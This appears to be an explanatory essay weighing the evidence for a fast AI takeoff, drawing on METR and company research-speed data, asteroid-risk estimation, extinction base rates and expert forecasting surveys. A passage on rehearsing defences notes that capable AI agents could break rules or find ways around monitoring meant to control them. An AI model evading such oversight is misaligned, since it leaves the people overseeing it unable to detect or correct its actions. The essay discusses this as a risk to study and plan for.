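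METR didn't measure these converted horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI's own data support much of Naam's case. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by August the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. But running time doesn't show whether the agents succeeded. In a second report, on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often they succeed without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

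These four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's time horizons. The table comes from fitting the kind of S-shaped curve METR uses and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, which isn't far from METR's trend, but at 80% it barely changes. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the data, though they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Someone can therefore make progress look rapid by citing the first row or slow by citing the second.

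The level is low in both rows. A 40-hour working week is 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap doesn't depend on requiring 80% reliability. The gap exists partly because METR mostly needs tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, while researchers often give vague instructions and know things about a project that the agent doesn't. Performance also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% at writing code for running and serving models.

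Other causes have less to do with ability. Naam addresses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% can't succeed, no agent can reach 80%. Impossible requests could therefore explain why the 80% horizon is so short and grows so slowly. They explain much less of the gap at 50%, because even if 20% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to complete only 62.5% of the rest.

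OpenAI's November figures also leave out tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. Over the six months to July, researchers intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting those would have more than doubled the success rate. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid unsuitable tasks.

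An unreliable agent can still speed up research if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking takes 15 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 15 minutes plus half of four hours, or 2¼ hours. If checking takes two hours, the agent saves no time. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds them up.

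How the gap affects a takeoff depends on whether the gap is growing. If horizons in real work double as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap puts real work five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening every month. OpenAI's figures support this clearly at an 80% success rate but only slightly at 50%.

### Whether checkable work is enough

Naam's critique is about ordinary research tasks. METR's update addresses the harder question of whether AI can decide what is worth researching, and its results are discouraging for anyone who expects full automation soon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

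In a test at Anthropic, Claude could often improve on a researcher's bad decision but rarely on a good one. The company's researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

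AI does much better once somebody has defined success. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

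The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that progress on checkable work will be enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research is one of the exceptions because so much of it has measurable goals. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve such scores tend to help elsewhere too. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. An AI that is narrowly good at AI research could therefore produce AI that is good at many things.

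Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing the right measure is most of the work. A model can raise its score on a badly chosen measure without getting better at what people want. Patel replies that general measures already exist and gives several examples. This is a fair answer for the first stage of training, where predicting text has worked as a goal for years, but it is less convincing for later stages. METR's result supports Wu for now, because designing a test of AI means deciding what to measure, and METR's staff found every attempt useless.

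Patel has a stronger reply to the worry that better training data has to come from people. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in initial training than model designs did. The main improvements in data were better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI might learn to do it too. The comparison covers only initial training, and the later stages may depend more on experts.

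There are hints that AI's share of the ideas is growing. When OpenAI's researchers were asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained that the agents had poor research judgement, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output in August.

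### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the doubling might not last. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, explains why doubling the pace requires AI to make researchers far more than twice as productive. Models improve through both better software and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, their labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²). After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so Cotra estimates that researchers' labour would now have to be about ten times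 as productive.

Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI gives only a temporary boost. Suppose that software quality and research effort both normally triple each year, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues found, that r is 1, and that AI suddenly doubles total research effort. The table shows how the pace of progress changes if AI's help stays at that level, and how much AI would have to multiply research effort to keep the pace doubled.

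| Time since the speed-up | Pace if AI's help stays the same | Help needed to keep the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 times normal | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.5-fold |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 18-fold |

If AI's contribution stays fixed, the pace gradually returns to normal, and software ends up twice as good as it would have been, which equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. The pace stays doubled only if AI's contribution triples every year, on top of the usual growth in staff and computing power.

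The one-off speed-up in the table, a single doubling in October 2025, averages about 1.5 times the normal pace over its first year. A doubling could therefore account for METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. A one-off jump would have to be about 3.5-fold to average 1.9, so if that figure is right, AI's help more likely grew during the year. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 therefore matters a lot, though the comparison is rough because the index also reflects larger training runs.

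AI models could help their developers more and more without creating a self-sustaining loop. A loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating with no extra staff or hardware, and no company has stopped adding those. Anthropic, for example, has kept adding computing power, and its newer models may help more partly because it trained them on more chips.

The index will provide some evidence over the next year or so. If its growth falls back towards the old rate while computing power keeps growing steadily, the speed-up was a one-off. If its growth rises well above twice the old rate, AI's help is increasing faster than research gets harder. One new model won't be enough to tell these cases apart, because its score could be another jump followed by a slow decline. Several releases in a row would be better evidence, especially if tests on which models still have room to improve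 show the same pattern.

Companies could learn more from experiments that give randomly chosen teams this year's model, last year's model or none, and compare how much each team improves a training method with the same computing power. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's help is growing as fast as the table requires. Accidental experiments are harder to interpret. In August OpenAI imposed security restrictions that cut the number of chips running reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that work to other models, and total computing use barely changed.

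Data on how researchers spend their time would also help. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of that time and become the main bottlenecks. If researchers spend a growing share of their week choosing experiments, checking results and waiting for chips, faster programming will help less and less, as in the two-task example. If AI takes over those tasks as well, and METR's staff start to find its tests useful, limited computing power would be the most obvious remaining reason to expect a slowdown.

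## Compare the evidence with that for an asteroid impact

The measurements from a handful of AI companies cover a few years. Scientists who estimate the chance of an asteroid impact can use craters going back billions of years and a catalogue of tens of thousands of orbits. Asteroids are a useful comparison because governments already pay to guard against them, although nobody alive has seen a large one hit the Earth.

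### Counting asteroids and craters

Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid about 10 km across struck off the coast of what is now Mexico. Dust, ash and sulphates blocked out the sun, and every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms died out, according to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*. Impacts of that size are extremely rare. Smaller ones are more common because there are far more small asteroids.

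To estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, astronomers multiply the number of near-Earth asteroids by the chance that any one of them hits in a given year. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million asteroids over 150 years. Three of them hit the Earth, which is 4 hits per billion asteroid-years. About 22,800 real near-Earth asteroids are larger than 140 m, big enough to devastate a region, so one should hit roughly every 11,000 years. One more or one fewer simulated hit would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

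Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) used a more detailed model in *NEOMOD 3* and found about half that rate. The table shows their results, with the last column calculated from the intervals.

| Diameter above | Asteroids near the Earth | Average time between impacts | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 20,000 | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| 1 km | 830 | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
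| 5 km | – | 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |

A twofold disagreement is small for an event this rare. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates for asteroids of roughly 140 m and above, the oldest from 1941, and all but one are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The estimate has changed little even as astronomers have discovered thousands of asteroids. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered asteroids are probably "known unknowns", with orbits similar to those of asteroids already catalogued.

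Craters on the Moon provide a separate check on the NEOMOD 3 model. Its predicted rate of crater formation is between the rates from two published crater counts. The model does worse on very small asteroids. It predicts that one larger than 10 m hits the Earth every 40 years, while observations of fireballs suggest every 10 years. Nesvorný and colleagues could find this error because people had counted fireballs. They call it a problem and suggest possible causes.

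Surveys have also shown which asteroids are not a threat. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so astronomers have found about 95% of them. They have also found 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 m, about 45% of the total, with an estimated 14,000 left to find. Other estimates of the total give slightly different shares. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% in February 2026.

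None of the known asteroids of these sizes has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth in the next century, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. If those are as likely to hit as asteroids of their size in general, the chance of an impact by an asteroid larger than 1 km falls from 1 in 6,400 per century to about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids larger than 140 m, it falls only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 360. These estimates leave out comets that take centuries or longer to orbit the sun. Astronomers know less about these comets, which can arrive three times as fast as a typical asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass.

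Good evidence that asteroids are dangerous hasn't been enough to get the search for them done on time. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids above 140 m by 2020. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) predicts that a new space telescope will raise the share found to about 76% after a five-year survey. NASA plans to launch that telescope by 2028.

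### An asteroid that might have hit

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. As more observations came in, the estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1%, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* calls it the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first threat notice about it. Further observations then ruled out an impact on Earth.

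The chance can rise in this way even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose early observations show only that it will cross the Earth's path somewhere on a line 1.2 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1.1% of the line. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.2%, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. Once the line is too short to include the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

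The fact that the estimate had tripled was no reason to expect it to keep rising. If 3.1% was the right figure, about 97 of every 100 asteroids in that position would miss, and the estimate for each of those would eventually fall to zero.

When the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and most astronomers expected not to see it again until 2028. An international team calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it on two dates in February 2026, and it did. The new observations reduced the uncertainty in its position from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds (a degree is 3.6 million milliarcseconds). AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, plus or minus 800 km, and can't hit the Earth in the next 100 years. NASA (2026) explains that the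 new observations made the prediction more precise and that the asteroid's orbit didn't shift.

### Testing a defence

In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide that orbits a larger one. The crash changed the time Dimorphos takes to orbit by 33 minutes and its speed by 2.6 mm per second. The mission cost $324.5 million, or about a dollar per American.

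A change of 2.6 mm per second adds up to about 820 km over ten years. For an asteroid orbiting the sun, the effect is about three times as large, roughly 2,500 km, because a change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes. That is less than half of the Earth's radius, so deflecting an asteroid of this size that was heading for the centre of the Earth would take about 26 years' warning, a harder push or several spacecraft. The surveys matter because they provide the warning. NASA has no deflection mission ready to launch, so a successful test doesn't mean that the Earth has a working defence.

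### Five tests

| Test | Asteroid impact | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened before? | Yes, many times | No |
| Do experts agree on the mechanism? | Yes for the orbits, less so for the effects of a large impact | No |
| Can anyone count how often it happens? | Yes | No |
| Can people rehearse a defence? | Yes, at full scale for an asteroid of about 150 m | Only against weaker AI |
| Do human choices affect the hazard? | Only through deflection | Yes, at every stage |

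The difference in mechanism is smaller than it looks. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, but nobody can test a model of what a 5 km asteroid would do to the climate and harvests, so researchers use volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests as substitutes. For a takeoff, researchers disagree about an earlier step, whether progress would accelerate at all, because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

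Rehearsing with today's AI has some value because a company can test whether its monitoring catches an AI agent that breaks the rules, or whether staff can shut down a large training run quickly. But a method that controls today's systems could fail against much more capable ones that find ways around it. The DART test on Dimorphos doesn't have this limitation, because a larger asteroid couldn't try to avoid a spacecraft either.

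Human choice makes a takeoff much harder to predict than an asteroid impact. The orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4 didn't depend on what anyone believed, so each observation brought astronomers closer to a fixed answer. A takeoff depends on what companies build, how much computing power they buy and what governments allow, and many of those decisions haven't been made. A forecast can even affect the outcome. If a warning leads companies to slow down and no takeoff follows, nobody will know whether the warning was wrong or prevented one. But people can also choose to stop building a dangerous system, an option they don't have with an asteroid.

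### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

People sometimes argue that human extinction must be very unlikely because humanity has survived for so long. This is a good argument when applied to natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

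If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

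This calculation may be biased, because anyone who makes it must belong to a species that survived, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the problem by assuming that a species becomes able to study its own history at some random time. In their simplest model, allowing for the bias raises the limits by a factor of less than two. The increase is small because, if extinction were very likely every century, the few species that became scientific in time would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

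The correction could be much larger if a species always needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals, which is less open to the objection.

The calculation works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the period, so it does not work for new technologies. The table applies the one-in-ten standard to four track records.

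| Track record | Years survived | Probable upper limit on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| Natural hazards, *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 35 |
| AI far beyond human level | 0 | None |

Surviving eighty-one years with nuclear weapons rules out very little, even if the risk had been constant. For AI far beyond human level, the time of exposure t is zero, so e^(−μt) equals 1 for any μ, and our survival so far is equally compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in a billion and one of 1 in 2. Survival therefore isn't evidence that the risk is high or low, and evidence about it has to come from somewhere else.

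Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The one in a thousand is only an assumption, and they acknowledge that this part of their case is much more speculative.

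### One in a million and one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. He put the chance for unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human values, at about one in ten. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, which didn't revisit asteroids, Ord repeated the AI figure. He said that none of the four estimates he reviewed had moved far and that the picture for AI was mixed. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

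The AI figure comes from multiplying two opinions. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction*, Ord combined a typical expert's view that there is a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humans this century with a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. Other people would get 40% if they chose 80% and 50%, or 0.2% if they chose 10% and 2%, and no count of past events can show which estimate is right.

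*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article by a data scientist, makes this criticism of Ord's estimates in general. It distinguishes frequencies, which come from repeated events, from degrees of belief, and argues that Ord's figures are mainly useful as a ranking. The asteroid figure has much better support because astronomers have counted most of what goes into it.

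But estimates of asteroid risk also depend on judgement. The article cites a 2022 estimate by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord's figure covers more outcomes, since an existential catastrophe could also be a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Both estimates require a judgement about how large an asteroid would have to be to do that much damage, and nobody has observed how such an impact would affect a world with farms and cities.

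The weak evidence for the AI figure doesn't make the two risks equal. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids. Even if the AI estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk is still 1 in 10,000, or 100 times his figure for asteroids. A critic who wants to reverse the ranking has to give reasons for a far lower number, and the subjectivity of the estimate isn't such a reason. But the estimate can't rule out a far lower number either, because very little in it rests on measurement.

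Ord's one in ten includes catastrophes that follow a slow takeoff and leaves out fast takeoffs that end well, so it is also not the chance of a fast takeoff. Someone could think a fast takeoff is impossible and still accept much of Ord's figure, or expect a fast takeoff and think the figure far too high.

### A disputed idea that proved right

Scientists didn't always have such good evidence about impacts. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. They had found that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Many geologists and palaeontologists preferred explanations such as volcanic eruptions or gradual changes in climate, and nobody had identified a crater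 of the right age.

In 1991 researchers identified a crater about 180 km wide, buried beneath Chicxulub on the coast of Mexico. Three years later, astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. This removed any doubt that large impacts still happen, though it couldn't show what had killed the dinosaurs. Nugent and colleagues call an impact the most likely cause of the extinction, so some uncertainty remains.

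In 1979 most experts didn't believe that impacts caused mass extinctions, and they were probably wrong. The lack of agreement about a fast takeoff is therefore weak evidence against it. But this example is famous because the idea succeeded. In 1984 astronomers proposed that the sun has an unseen companion star, nicknamed Nemesis, which sends comets towards the Earth about every 26 million years. Later sky surveys found no such star. Controversy wasn't evidence for either idea. The asteroid hypothesis gained acceptance because it implied that clay of the same age around the world would contain iridium and that there would be a huge crater, and researchers then found both.

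The dispute also did no harm, because no large asteroid was approaching during the eleven years geologists spent looking for the crater. People who disagree about a takeoff may have less time to settle the question.

### Evidence that could arrive in time

The clearest sign of a fast takeoff would be software progress that keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research, but that sign might come too late. The table compares the first year of the earlier 17-month and nine-year examples.

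| Months since full automation | Doublings if r = 1.39 | Doublings if r = 0.7 | How much better the software is with the higher r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.6-fold |

After six months, the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is far too imprecise to detect a difference of 8%. After a year the difference would be clear, but the faster case would be only about five months from the last of its nine doublings. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 eight years before its possible impact.

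Researchers therefore need to look for evidence before full automation. The asteroid explosions over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013 were far too small to threaten humanity, but such events help scientists check how often asteroids of different sizes arrive. The equivalent for AI would be the partial speed-ups in AI research that each new model brings. If these speed-ups grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, a fast takeoff becomes more likely. This evidence would still be weaker than a count of impacts, because nobody knows whether small speed-ups lead to large ones in any regular way.

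Astronomers also share their data. By August 2025 they had sent nearly 500 million observations of near-Earth objects to the Minor Planet Center, which makes them available for others to check. AI companies keep most of their more informative measurements to themselves. A shared record of research speed, computing power and the work AI does would let outsiders test a company's conclusions, though it would need some protection for trade secrets.

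Before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, the International Asteroid Warning Network had decided to issue a notice for any asteroid larger than 10 m with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. When the estimate passed 1%, nobody had to argue about whether the risk was high enough. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven progress is less independent, because the company both sets the threshold and controls most of the evidence on whether it has been crossed.

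## Settle on a probability when models and experts disagree

There is no record of past takeoffs, so any probability has to come from models, expert opinion and judgement. People responsible for safety often have to work this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article about public warnings of disaster, gives the example of the engineers who had no large statistical trials to cite when they tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide even if rough, disputed probabilities are all they have.

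A more practical problem is that almost every published figure is about something close to a fast takeoff but not quite the same.

### Surveys from before 2025

The older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050. The median estimate of the chance that AI would greatly surpass humans was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years.

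In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Three of the questions are about a takeoff. "Human-level" here means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

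| Question | Median answer in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Will machines be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level? | 10% |
| Will technology worldwide improve around ten times as fast within two years of that point? | 20% |
| If AI does nearly all research, could technological progress become more than ten times as fast in under five years? | About even |

Averaging these answers gives about 27%, which isn't the probability of any single event. A takeoff lasting months is a narrower event than the one in the last row, so including that row probably makes the average too high. The top row is the closest match, but it allows two years, which makes 10% too high for a takeoff lasting months. It also counts those two years only from when machines beat people at every task, including physical ones, and much of a takeoff in intellectual work could be over by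 then.

Wording alone can shift experts' answers by decades. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to work in the field. The analysis also adds some uncertainty, because respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to decide how to turn these into curves and then combine them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

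Forecasting tournaments have focused on the harm AI might cause rather than the speed of takeoff. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars). According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer after structured debate.

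The institute then spent weeks with 22 superforecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out why. At the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Knowing the answer to the best near-term question they found would have closed only about 5% of the gap. But their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become so powerful, rather than whether powerful AI is dangerous.

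### The newest expert panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly questioned a panel of 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

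The two can be very different. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress no chance, would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call the progress rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's first revision of its answers, made in spring 2026. The panel finished answering on 11 May, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's major proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its views may have changed since. A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute was closer to the right question because it was about years of AI progress happening in months, but it is even older.

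Averages also hide how divided experts are. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If half of a group says 2% and the other half says 60%, the average is 31%, which nobody in the group believes. The average can still be the best probability to use for someone who can't tell which half is right.

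### How far forecasters underestimated AI

The 2022 tournament included four questions about AI progress that have since been answered. Three were about test scores by mid-2025, and the fourth was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
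|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single observation, which favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65 to 1. At 2.5 to 1, someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now put roughly 70% of the weight on the experts. That raises the combined extinction estimate from 1.7% to 2.3%. Ignoring the superforecasters would raise it only to 3%.

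More recent forecasts have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several forecasts from the institute's new panel with the actual results. Todd was on the panel, and the first two forecasts below are Todd's own, which were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
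| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. OpenAI used AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems in September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that this would happen around 2054. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave it no more than a 30% chance of happening by 2040.

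Forecasters' record doesn't justify doubling or tripling every probability about AI. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Open Philanthropy's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar pattern in an earlier tournament, where forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing and economic figures, with no overall bias. Some individual forecasts for 2025 were also too high, and a review by Epoch AI concluded that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much as a result.

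The record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach a given test score earlier than most forecasters say, but a weaker reason to expect a fast takeoff, which also depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance before seeing these results should raise that to 18% if such rapid progress is twice as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one that isn't, or to 14% if it is one and a half times as likely.

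Naam (2026), a sceptic, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that this estimate could do so too.

### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.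 If both happened on that schedule, it would be a fast takeoff, or close to one.

Their earlier forecasts have moved in both directions. These are the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, usually the member who expects the fastest progress:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 |
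| Around January 2026 | AI replaces human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecasts use different milestones, so not all of their dates are comparable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their date for AI replacing programmers earlier, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, they moved the dates earlier again.

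The AI Futures Project's record is good by the standards of the field, though it has tended to overestimate the pace of progress while other forecasters have tended to underestimate it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group has since raised to about 75%. Three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

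The November forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this speedup at less than 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

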